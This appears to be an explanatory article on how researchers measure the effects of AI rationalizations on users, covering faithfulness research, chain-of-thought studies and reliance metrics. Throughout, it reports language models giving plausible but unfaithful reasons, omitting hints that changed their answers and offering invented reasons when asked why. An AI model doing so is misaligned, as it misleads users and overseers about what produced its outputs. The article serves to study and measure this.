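# Measuring how AI rationalizations affect users: user studies of explanation interfaces

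## What a rationalization is and what it could do to a user

Many AI systems give reasons for their outputs. A credit-scoring program lists the factors that lowered an applicant's score, and a chatbot writes out its working before it answers. Some of these reasons are rationalizations, meaning that they sound right but do not report what produced the output. Psychologists and computer scientists run studies with human participants to measure whether people who read rationalizations believe them, follow worse advice because of them, or start rationalizing too.

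*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts a simple case documented by Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. A model is given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer is 4. It writes several steps of working that end in 4, including a cosine of 0.8, or 4/5, that makes the answer seem to follow. Lindsey and colleagues traced which internal parts of the model had contributed to the text and found that the model had worked backwards from the hinted 4 to the 0.8 needed to reach it. The written steps present the cosine as the reason for the answer and omit the hint.

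A student who used this model to check a homework answer would think the working was an independent check. If the student's answer of 4 had been wrong, the working would still have supported it.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers were conflating two properties of explanations. A faithful explanation accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's output, while a plausible explanation convinces people. An explanation can have either property without the other. They give the example of a component that learns to write explanations by imitating ones written by people. Its training rewards convincing text, but nothing connects that text to the model's decision. They also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something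 out.

A rationalization is a plausible but unfaithful explanation, meaning that it sounds convincing but doesn't accurately describe how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that this may be the worst combination in a courtroom, where a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the attached reasons produced it.

Faithfulness is a claim about causes, so researchers test it by changing something and observing the output. Barez and colleagues point out that if a reasoning step can be replaced with its negation without changing the answer, the step was irrelevant to the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a faithful route, where the information that decides the answer passes through the written reasoning, and a second route, where it goes directly from the prompt to the answer. The paper's main example of the second route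 is a misleading hint that changes the answer while the reasoning stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint.

As that example shows, a reader cannot tell the two apart from the text alone, because nearly the same text can accompany two different causes. Jacovi and Goldberg argue more generally that people who could judge whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Participants' ratings of an explanation therefore measure its plausibility.

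Experiments with AI readers show that a model's written reasoning reveals little about which steps affected its answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted a model 50 times from each point in its reasoning and counted how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, two self-checking remarks looked equally important, but the first left the chance of reaching that answer unchanged while the other raised it from about 52% to about 94%. The researchers then asked language models to identify the steps that mattered from the text alone. The best model without special training scored one-ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed.

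Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested a model as the reader on a different task. They took Reddit posts whose writers ask whether they behaved badly, and added the user's own opinion to the prompt. In half of the cases the opinion had flipped the model's verdict, and in the other half the model gave the same verdict without it. A stronger model, Opus 4.8, read each transcript and explained the verdict. It attributed every verdict to the user's opinion, and so did no better than chance. It did better on the narrower question of whether removing the opinion would change the verdict. For one of the two models under study, it answered yes in 67% of the cases where the verdict would change and in 12% of those where it would not; for the other, the figures were 32% and 3%. Human readers may do better or worse than Opus, but the difference between the two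 questions matters for any study that asks participants what caused an output, because people asked why may give a plausible story, while researchers can check their answers about whether a specific change would alter the output.

### The forms that users see

The explanation interface is the part of a system's display that shows users reasons for an output. Older interfaces mostly present parts of the input as the reasons. A list of feature weights gives each factor, such as income or age, a number for how much it contributed to the output. A heat map colours the words or image regions that supposedly mattered most. Researchers can test a heat map of text by erasing the highlighted words and seeing whether the output changes.

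A post-hoc explanation is text generated after an answer to account for it. Because it is text, it can name any cause, including one that played no part in the answer. Some designers have deliberately built systems that produce such explanations. In *Human-centered Explainable AI*, Ehsan and Riedl (2020) describe a system that explains an AI agent's moves in the video game Frogger as if a human player had made them and were thinking aloud. They call the method rationale generation, and an earlier paper on it uses the word "Rationalization" approvingly in its title. The system learned from people who explained their own moves as they played. Ehsan and Riedl acknowledge that the method gives up an accurate view of the agent's decision process in return for a fast account that people can relate to.

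Their user studies tested one version of the system that received only the part of the screen the agent considered, and another that received the whole screen and so could cite things the agent had ignored. Participants generally preferred detailed rationales, which the whole-screen version was meant to supply. Asking people which explanation they like can therefore favour the less faithful one.

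A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer. Because it comes first, it can shape the answer, which a post-hoc explanation cannot. Users of the leading commercial models seldom see a full trace and at most read a summary. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that OpenAI has not published raw traces since 2024 and that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy. When OpenAI released the reasoning behind a celebrated mathematical proof in 2026, it published a version rewritten by two human experts with the help of another OpenAI model. A summary can differ from the trace, and the trace can also differ from the computation that produced the answer.

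### How often language models give unfaithful reasons

In an influential 2023 study, Turpin and colleagues rearranged the answer options in a prompt's example questions so that the correct one was always in the same position. Barez and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position on the next question, and that their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The models' written reasoning never mentioned the ordering. When the option in that position was wrong, the models wrote detailed arguments for it.

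Developers have since trained models to write long traces before they answer, but these traces can still omit what influenced the answer. Chen and colleagues tested two such models in 2025, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the trace mentioned its influence 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all of which pointed to the same wrong option. One hint was that a Stanford professor believed in that option; another was that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. A hint counted as influential when the answer moved to the hinted option:

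answer with hint = hinted option, and answer without hint ≠ hinted option

The acknowledgment rate is then

(influenced cases in which the trace acknowledges the hint) / (all influenced cases)

Traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 influenced cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, with no strong relation to model size. It also varied widely by kind of hint, from 35.5% for the supposed earlier answer to 53.9% for the professor and 79.4% for a leaked answer key.

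These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in the study by Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Classifying the same traces with a second method gave an overall rate of 82.6%. The range across models is better evidence than any single figure, and under either method the models left a substantial share of hints unacknowledged.

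Traces also mention the hint more often than visible answers do. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched traces and answers separately for words that refer to the hint, in 10,506 cases where the model had followed it. Both texts contained such words in 32.4% of cases, only the trace in 55.4%, only the answer in 0.5%, and neither in 11.8%. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, referred to the hint in 93% of its traces and in none of its 819 answers. Keyword searches are imprecise, because a text can contain the word "expert" without citing the expert as a reason, or refer to a hint without using the listed words. By this measure, though, a user who saw only the answer would have found no mention of the hint in about two thirds of these cases.

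Asking a model afterwards why it gave an answer helps little. Karvonen and colleagues asked two models "why did you answer X?" after a cue had changed their answers. Without special training, the models named the cue in between 0% and 38% of cases, depending on the model and the type of question. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, a list that almost always includes Einstein, and inserted a reason to leave him out into the reasoning trace. The models usually left him out, but when asked why, they offered other reasons, such as a wish to represent different fields. When the inserted reason was a declared hatred of humans, the three models disclosed it in 1.0%, 5.1% and 17.9% of follow-ups. When it was milder, that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name,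 they disclosed it in 14.2%, 35.3% and 70.9%. The middle figure in each set, for DeepSeek-R1, is probably too low, because Hao and colleagues counted every follow-up, including those about lists that still contained Einstein, which made up 26% to 44% of this model's lists.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can omit an influence without being unfaithful. A short text cannot list every influence, and the reasons it does give may have affected the answer. They sampled each model's reasoning many times and checked whether at least one sample mentioned the hint. With the professor hint, the chance of at least one mention approached 90% for one model after 16 samples, which suggests that its first trace was incomplete. The chance stayed below 50% for the other two models, and extra samples hardly raised it for hints hidden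 in metadata or visual marks. They also found that an unmentioned hint can affect the answer by changing what the trace argues.

Because of this objection, the share of traces that omit a hint can't be read as the share that are rationalizations. Counting omissions can also miss rationalizations, since a trace can mention the hint and still have no clear effect on the answer. Du and colleagues told a small model that an expert had judged the writer of a post to be in the right, and 58 of 100 verdicts flipped to agree. With the remark in the prompt, only 15% of traces contained any step that clearly moved the verdict, compared with 58% without it. The remaining traces had no such step, whether or not they mentioned the expert. For a user, though, an incomplete explanation can have the same effect as an unfaithful one, because someone who reads a single explanation that omits the hint does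 not learn about it.

Planted hints are also artificial, so Karvonen and colleagues looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find its causes. In one case, a model misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" cut the errors to 1 in 30. When untrained models explained such behaviours, their explanations did not help five AI readers predict which edits would change the behaviour. Mayne and colleagues had found in 2026 that self-explanations do help with such predictions, but their study covered classifications of data in tables, where the possible causes are few and plainly labelled.

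### The same failure in people

In psychology, a rationalization is a reason someone gives for a choice that the reason did not produce. The classic source on such misreports is *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. None gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that position had influenced them when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often lack access to the causes of their behaviour and instead report a cause that seems plausible. Observers who know only the circumstances tend to give much the same explanation.

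Language models show a similar pattern. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly through a shortcut that works like a lookup table for numbers of about that size. When asked how it did this, the model described the textbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on the same data about how one of them behaves, and that model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other did, although earlier experiments on this kind of self-knowledge found a different result. The similarity is only in the reports, so a model need not have motives or intend to deceive.

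### What a study with users can ask

Measurements on models show that rationalizations exist, but not how they affect users. Three questions cover most of those effects.

Users may well take the stated reason for the real cause, since specialists do. Barez and colleagues estimate that 217 of 1,000 recent papers on written reasoning base a central claim on the assumption that the text shows how the model works. To test users, a study can ask participants what produced an output, or what change to the input would alter it. It needs a comparison group that sees the same outputs without reasons, because people make their own guesses about the cause, much as Opus blamed the user's opinion every time. It also helps to include a group that reads a faithful explanation, because if its members are just as wrong about the cause, the problem is how people read explanations in general.

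To test whether a rationalization changes users' decisions, researchers measure reliance, which is whether users act on the advice, as distinct from whether they say they trust it. This requires a comparison group that receives the same advice with no reason attached. Suppose that 60 of 100 participants accept a piece of wrong advice that comes with a rationalization. If only 40 of 100 accept it without one, the rationalization misled 20 more people, but if 60 do, it did no harm. Researchers have to assign participants to the groups at random, because users who choose to open an explanation may be more doubtful or more diligent than those who do not. Some studies add a sham explanation, which carries no information about the model, to separate the effect of the content from the effect of seeing any reason at all.

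An explanation can improve users' decisions even if it is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to accept the model's answer when the map looked sensible, and they would perform better, although every map would misrepresent what the model used. Researchers therefore need to test faithfulness separately, on the model, before they can attribute an effect on users' decisions to rationalization.

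An AI's rationalization might lead users to rationalize too, meaning that they construct or adopt reasons for a conclusion that those reasons did not produce. A loan officer might reject an applicant on a first impression, read the AI's remark about unstable income, and later cite unstable income as the reason for the decision. People also do this without AI, as the stockings experiment shows, and in experiments on choice blindness they even defend choices they never made. Counting the users who rationalize therefore does not show whether the AI caused it. Researchers need a comparison group that makes the same decisions without the AI's reasons, and they need to record each participant's leaning before the explanation appears. Otherwise they cannot distinguish an officer who was persuaded by the remark from one who had already decided and used it as a justification.

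## What to record: the outcome measures, worked through on one study

Studies of explanation interfaces usually record several outcomes, and their conclusions can depend on which one the researchers emphasise. A May 2026 experiment reports enough detail to calculate most of the common measures from the same set of decisions, and these measures give conflicting results.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates eight problems each from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The model DeepSeek R1 had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. The researchers wanted people who could follow an explanation but could rarely solve the problem, because anyone who can solve it does not need the explanation.

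Palod and colleagues randomly assigned participants to five groups of 25. One group saw only the problem and R1's answer. Each of the other groups also saw one text: R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided text arguing that the answer was correct, or a two-sided text giving reasons why it might or might not be correct. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided and two-sided texts from the problem and the answer alone. The one-sided text is a rationalization by construction, since V3 had no access to whatever led R1 to its answer. The study did not test whether R1's traces were faithful.

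### Acceptance of right and wrong advice

To find out whether a rationalization changes users' decisions, researchers need at least two rates:

H = (right answers that users accept) / (all right answers they see)

F = (wrong answers that users accept) / (all wrong answers they see)

F is the rate of over-reliance. In the answer-only group, participants accepted 60.4% of right answers and 54.2% of wrong ones. With the one-sided text, participants accepted 74.0% of right answers and 58.0% of wrong ones.

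The rationalization raised F by 3.8 percentage points. Each group made about 100 judgments of wrong answers (the published percentages imply 96 in two of the groups), which gives a 95% interval of about ±14 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 18. H rose by 13.6 points, with an interval of about ±13, so the rationalization more clearly increased how often participants accepted right answers. Both intervals treat every judgment as independent, but each participant made eight, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

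### Sensitivity and response criterion

An explanation can raise H by helping users recognise right answers or by making them more willing to accept any answer. Signal detection theory separates these effects by treating H as the hit rate and F as the false-alarm rate. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the same scheme to people who receive AI advice.

The theory assumes that each answer strikes the user as more or less convincing, and that the user accepts it if it passes some threshold. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average right answer and the average wrong answer on this scale, in standard deviations. The response criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models deciding when to act, gives the standard formulas:

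d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means users accept right and wrong answers equally often. A negative c means they lean towards accepting answers.

For the one-sided text, z(0.740) is 0.643 and z(0.580) is 0.202. Their difference, d′, is 0.44, and half their sum with the sign reversed, c, is −0.42. Without an explanation, d′ was 0.16 and c was −0.18. Participants who read the rationalization were more willing to accept answers, but they also distinguished right answers from wrong ones somewhat better. If their willingness had changed but d′ had stayed at 0.16, they would have accepted about 69% of right answers and 63% of wrong ones, instead of 74% and 58%.

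The same calculation for all five groups, alongside other measures from the study, gives:

| What participants saw | H | F | d′ | c | Accuracy | False trust | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 | 53.1% | 47.3% | not asked |
| One-sided text | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 | 58.0% | 43.9% | 83.0% |
| Two-sided text | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 | 60.4% | 40.9% | 72.4% |
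| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 | 60.5% | 41.9% | 56.5% |
| Trace summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 | 57.5% | 43.6% | 64.0% |

All these sensitivities are low. A d′ of 0.57 corresponds to judging about 60% of answers correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. The differences between groups are also uncertain, because each rise in d′ over the answer-only group has an interval of about ±0.5 and the largest rise is 0.41.

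Calculating d′ for each participant brings a further difficulty. Someone who accepts all four right answers has an H of 1, and z(1) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a common correction, which for AI advice would be:

corrected H = (right answers accepted + 0.5) / (right answers seen + 1)

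The same correction applies to F. A participant who accepts all four right answers then has an H of 0.9. If they also reject all four wrong answers, their d′ is 2.56, the highest possible score with eight problems.

The values in the table avoid this problem by pooling each group's judgments, but pooling can understate sensitivity when participants differ in their readiness to accept. Suppose two people each have a d′ of 1, but one accepts 93% of right answers and 69% of wrong ones, while the other accepts 31% and 7%. Their pooled rates are 62% and 38%, which give a d′ of only 0.62. Researchers who pool should check that a difference in d′ between groups isn't just due to participants in one group varying more in their readiness to accept.

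The formulas also assume that right and wrong answers vary equally in how convincing they seem. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) proposes an alternative measure of sensitivity, A′, that does not assume normal curves. It runs from 0.5 (no discrimination) to 1 (perfect discrimination). In Palod and colleagues' data, A′ ranges from 0.56 for the answer alone to 0.68 for the trace, and it ranks the five groups in the same order as d′.

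### How the verdict depends on the measure

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the two-sided text improves users' ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The values of c support "persuasive" for the trace and the one-sided text, since both made participants more willing to accept answers. But sensitivity (d′) was higher with every kind of explanation than with none, and highest with the trace, which does not support the rest of their conclusion.

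Participants who saw the two-sided text accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than the answer-only group did. By the researchers' figures, so did those who saw the trace summary, with an H of 66.0% and an F of 51.0%, and those who saw the full trace, although their F was only 0.2 points below that of the answer-only group. The researchers also describe the two-sided text as the only condition with this result, which contradicts their figures.

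Their main measure is what they call false trust:

false trust = (wrong answers that users accept) / (all answers that users accept)

False trust was highest, at 47.3%, in the group that saw no explanation. Palod and colleagues attribute this to participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to judge an answer without an explanation. In their introduction, however, they write that traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased false trust over this baseline. The one-sided text led participants to accept more wrong answers but lowered false trust, because it increased their acceptance of right answers by more. A researcher who wants to know how often a rationalization misleads people should therefore report F.

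False trust also depends on how often the AI is right. If p is the share of right answers, then

false trust = (1 − p)F / [pH + (1 − p)F]

Palod and colleagues set p at 0.5. If participants had accepted answers at the same rates from an AI that was right 90% of the time, false trust would have been between 7% and 9% in all five groups. Accuracy, the share of judgments that are correct, also depends on p. At p = 0.5, accuracy is 60% with the two-sided text and 58% with the one-sided text. At p = 0.9, it would be 66% with the two-sided text and 71% with the one-sided text, because accepting more answers raises accuracy when most answers are right. People might behave differently with a more accurate AI. The formulas for H and F do not include p, so readers can use H and F to calculate the result for any value of p.

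*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026) illustrates the same problem with a different score, *appropriate reliance*, which usually means following right advice and overriding wrong advice. Adding explanations raised the score by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and by 3.8 with another. But the effect of explanations on whether people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against reading the gain as people getting better at telling the two apart. A general rise in acceptance will improve such a score whenever the AI is right more often than wrong.

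The significance tests in Palod and colleagues' appendix do not test whether a trace or a one-sided text is worse than no explanation, because they compare each group only with the two-sided group. Two of the 12 tests on participants' decisions were significant at the 5% level. Accuracy was lower with the answer alone than with the two-sided text (p = .032), and acceptance of wrong answers was higher with the one-sided text than with the two-sided text (p = .017). The second result comes from a model that allows for differences between participants and problems. A simple comparison of the two rates gives an interval that includes zero.

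The researchers designed the study for people who cannot solve the problem themselves. When participants said, before seeing R1's answer, that they could not solve the problem, their accuracy in judging the answer was 46.7% with the answer alone, 51.2% with the one-sided text, 56.7% with the two-sided text, 57.0% with the summary and 58.9% with the trace. The subgroups are small, but there is no sign that explanations made these participants worse at judging answers.

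A text written to defend every answer could help people spot wrong ones, possibly because a defence of a wrong answer tends to contain a visible flaw, such as a step that does not follow. This would be a real example of the case Jacovi and Goldberg imagined with their heat map, where an unfaithful explanation improves decisions. There is too little data to confirm this.

### Answers before and after the advice

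Most participants in this study never gave an answer of their own, so H and F include answers they would have believed anyway. Comparing averages with the answer-only group corrects for this, but it cannot show which individuals an explanation misled.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ask each participant to answer twice, once before the AI's advice and once after it. They then calculate two ratios from the cases in which either the participant's first answer or the advice was right, but not both:

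relative AI reliance = (cases in which the user switches to the right answer) / (cases in which the first answer is wrong and the advice is right)

relative self-reliance = (cases in which the user keeps the right answer) / (cases in which the first answer is right and the advice is wrong)

In their experiment, 199 people judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI's advice was wrong for half of the reviews. One group received only the advice, while the other also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without highlights and 38.9% with them (p = .05). Relative self-reliance was 71.9% and 69.5% respectively, a difference easily explained by chance. Schemmer and colleagues infer that the highlights did more than make people accept advice more often in general, because a general increase in acceptance would have reduced self-reliance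 significantly.

Signal detection analysis supports a more cautious reading. When a question has only two possible answers and the user and AI disagree, relative AI reliance is H and relative self-reliance is 1 − F. If we treat the published averages as pooled rates, d′ rises from 0.04 to 0.23 and c falls from 0.56 to 0.40, so both sensitivity and readiness to accept may have increased. The standard errors are also consistent with a fall in self-reliance of up to about 10 points. Comparing c with the values in Palod and colleagues' study means little, because c is positive here and negative there partly because these participants had already committed to a different answer.

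Researchers need to report both ratios, because a change that raises one can lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced higher relative AI reliance than explanations that listed features. But they also produced relative self-reliance somewhere between 1.0% and 24.6% lower than no explanation did.

Researchers in this field now routinely record the user's first answer, but they have not agreed on names for the outcomes that follow. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 asked for an answer before showing the advice. When a user is wrong at first, receives wrong advice and stays wrong, some researchers call this over-reliance, others call it detrimental reliance, and Schemmer and colleagues leave it out. The first answer, the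 advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. If a study publishes the count for each combination, readers can calculate any of these measures.

For numerical estimates, such as the price of a house, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

It is 0 when the user ignores the advice and 1 when the user adopts it. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review prints this fraction upside down and also misprints relative self-reliance.)

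If asking for a first answer is impractical, researchers can estimate acceptance from a group that decides without AI. *Beyond AI advice* divides the change that advice produced by the largest change it could have produced. If 50% of people answer a question correctly on their own and 70% do so with correct advice, accuracy has risen by 20 of a possible 50 percentage points, and the estimated H is 40%. The method gives only group averages, so it cannot show who changed their mind.

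Schemmer's two ratios are unsuitable for testing whether an AI's reasons lead users to rationalize, because both discard cases where the user agreed with the AI from the start. The loan officer who borrowed the AI's remark about unstable income is one such case. A study of user rationalization has to keep these cases and record the reasons participants give before and after the advice.

### Confidence

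A rationalization could harm users without changing any of their decisions, by making them more confident in their mistakes. H and F would not detect this, so researchers should also ask participants how confident they are in each judgment.

Calibration is the match between users' confidence and how often they are right. To measure it, researchers can ask for the probability that a judgment is correct, sort the judgments into groups with similar stated probabilities, and calculate

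calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all judgments in the group) × |average stated confidence − share correct|

Suppose a participant states 90% confidence in ten judgments and 60% in another ten, and gets six right in each set. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 30 points in the first set and matches it in the second, so the calibration error, which is the average gap, is 15 points.

Many studies use a scale from 1 to 7 instead, which does not yield probabilities. Researchers can then test whether people are more confident in their right judgments than in their wrong ones. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) describes a standard method, the type 2 receiver operating characteristic curve. Researchers vary the cut-off for "high confidence" and plot the share of right judgments above it against the share of wrong judgments above it. The area under the curve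 is the chance that a randomly chosen right judgment carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An area of 0.5 means that confidence does not distinguish right judgments from wrong ones. A rationalization that made people equally surer of both would raise average confidence but barely change the area.

Both of the studies above provide little evidence on this outcome. Palod and colleagues collected a confidence rating after every judgment but do not report the results. Schemmer and colleagues report that people felt more confident after receiving advice with highlights, but their table shows a smaller increase with highlights (0.06 points on a seven-point scale) than without them (0.19).

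### Checking and time

Explanations may also affect whether users check an answer. A user who finds the explanation persuasive might not open the source, redo the sum or ask a colleague. Researchers can record these actions directly, for instance by logging which documents participants open before they decide.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes between participants' use of the AI's explanation and of the underlying evidence. People who said they would rely on the system more tended to use its explanations slightly more often (a correlation of 0.26) and the evidence less often. These correlations do not establish whether trust discouraged people from checking the evidence or checking it reduced their trust.

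Palod and colleagues chose a setting in which participants could not verify the answers. This isolates the text's effect on judgment but rules out any effect on whether people check, which may account for much of the harm rationalizations do in ordinary use. Studying that effect requires participants who can check the answers but have some reason not to, such as the time it takes.

Time is easier to record than checking, but harder to interpret. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 user studies, lists completion time and interaction time among the common measures. A long reasoning trace takes longer to read than a short summary, so extra time doesn't necessarily mean that users thought more carefully. Comparing the time the same group spends on right and wrong answers is more informative, because extra time on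 the wrong ones suggests that users noticed a problem.

### Ratings of trust and helpfulness

Users' stated trust predicts their reliance only moderately. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants' ratings of trust and of their intention to rely on the system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, average trust was almost the same with highlights (4.40 out of 7) as without them (4.45). Relative AI reliance differed by nine points, an effect that a researcher who recorded only trust would have missed.

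Ratings can still give some evidence of whether users take a stated reason for the real cause. After each judgment, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided texts, 72.4% of the two-sided texts, 64.0% of the trace summaries and 56.5% of the full traces. The one-sided texts scored highest even though they came from a model that had never seen R1's reasoning. R1's own traces scored lowest, perhaps because raw traces are long and repetitive.

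The ratings were also related to participants' decisions. Participants accepted 86.7% of the answers whose traces they rated helpful, and judged 55.8% of those answers correctly. When they rated the traces unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of the answers and judged 66.7% correctly. A convincing trace may have led them to accept the answer. But participants rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so some may have decided first and then approved of the text that agreed with them. Asking for the rating before the judgment would avoid this, but might make people read more carefully than they otherwise would.

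### Ratings and proxy tasks can reverse the ranking

An experiment on nutrition suggests that users can rate the worse of two interfaces higher. A larger study would not fix this, because it would only make the ratings more precise.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, showed people 24 photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a given percentage of each meal's nutrients. A simulated AI also gave an answer, which was right 75% of the time, and an explanation. The explanation was either four photographs of meals that the AI classed as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. Each participant saw both kinds of explanation, in separate halves of the session.

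Participants trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients (3.68 out of 5, against 3.44 with photographs). When asked to choose, 63% preferred the version with ingredients and 68% found it more helpful. Their overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. But when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with photographs and only 48% with ingredients. When it was right, they answered correctly 78% of the time with photographs and 81% with ingredients. Since each question had two possible answers, these percentages can be converted into d′ and c. Listing ingredients made participants readier to accept the AI's answer (c was −0.46, against −0.22 with photographs) and worse at telling when it was wrong (d′ was about 0.83, against 1.10).

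Buçinca and colleagues also ran a proxy task, an artificial task that stands in for the real decision. A separate set of participants saw the true answer and the explanation, then guessed what the AI would decide. This measures simulatability, which relates to what users believe about the model, but researchers often treat it as a sign of how well people will decide with the model's help. Preferences were reversed in this task, with participants placing more trust in the AI that showed photographs and 62% preferring it. They guessed the AI's decision correctly 64% of the time with either kind of explanation, so the proxy task did not reveal the 15-point difference that appeared in real decisions.

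Buçinca and colleagues think mental effort explains the reversal. In the proxy task, people have to study the explanation to guess the AI's output, so they prefer the kind that takes less thought. Participants did rate the ingredient lists as more demanding in that task. In a real decision, people can skip the explanation and accept the AI's answer. The researchers suspect that many did so with the ingredient lists, and that the lists' apparent complexity made the AI seem more competent. They did not measure attention or effort during the real decisions, so this account is a hypothesis. The evidence for the reversal itself is stronger, because they repeated both experiments with almost identical designs and got the same main results.

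Methods of observing people can alter their behaviour in a similar way. When the researchers asked 11 people to think aloud while making the real decisions, eight preferred the photographs, as participants in the proxy task had. Thinking aloud probably made them pay more attention to the explanations. Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice may have a similar effect. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people performed best when they had to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. A study that uses Schemmer's ratios may therefore find less over-reliance than the same interface would produce among users who see the AI's answer first.

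## Experiments with sham, misleading and flawed explanations

To measure how rationalizations affect users' decisions, researchers need to know that the explanations users read were unfaithful, which they can seldom establish for a working model. Many researchers therefore write, commission or alter the explanations themselves, so they know that these don't describe what produced the AI's output. They show participants the output with one of these explanations, then compare them with participants who saw the same output with a different explanation or none.

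A sham explanation carries no information about the model, so any effect it has on users must come from being given a reason or from how the explanation is written. A misleading explanation carries some information but leads readers to a wrong conclusion, such as that a model ignores race when it actually uses it. A flawed explanation contains a mistake that an attentive reader could find, which tests whether people check what they read.

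An experiment of this kind can prove that unfaithful explanations are able to change what people believe or do, because the researchers assign the texts at random and know what is wrong with them. It cannot show how often deployed systems mislead people. For a system in use, the harm to decisions is roughly

extra mistakes accepted = (share of outputs that are wrong and come with a rationalization) × (share of users who read it) × (rise in F among those who read it)

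where F is, as before, the share of wrong answers that users accept. The experiments can estimate only the last factor, and only for the texts that the researchers chose. Suppose that a rationalization raises F by 10 percentage points, and that 5% of a system's answers are wrong and come with one. If every user reads it, users accept five extra mistakes per 1,000 answers. If one user in five reads it, they accept one.

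### The copying-machine experiment

Research on sham explanations began with requests between people. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) describes an experiment with 120 adults at a university library in New York. Just before someone started to use the copying machine, an experimenter asked to go first. Some people heard only the request, and some also heard a real reason: the experimenter was in a rush. Others heard the request with "because I have to make copies", which adds no information, since anyone asking to use a copying machine has copies to make. Langer and colleagues called this "placebic" information.

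The researchers expected people to agree to a favour out of habit when given any reason, but to attend to the content of the reason when the favour took more effort. The results fitted both predictions. When the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, 60% agreed without a reason, 93% with the empty reason and 94% with the real one. When the experimenter had more pages, the figures were 24%, 24% and 42%, so the empty reason had no effect.

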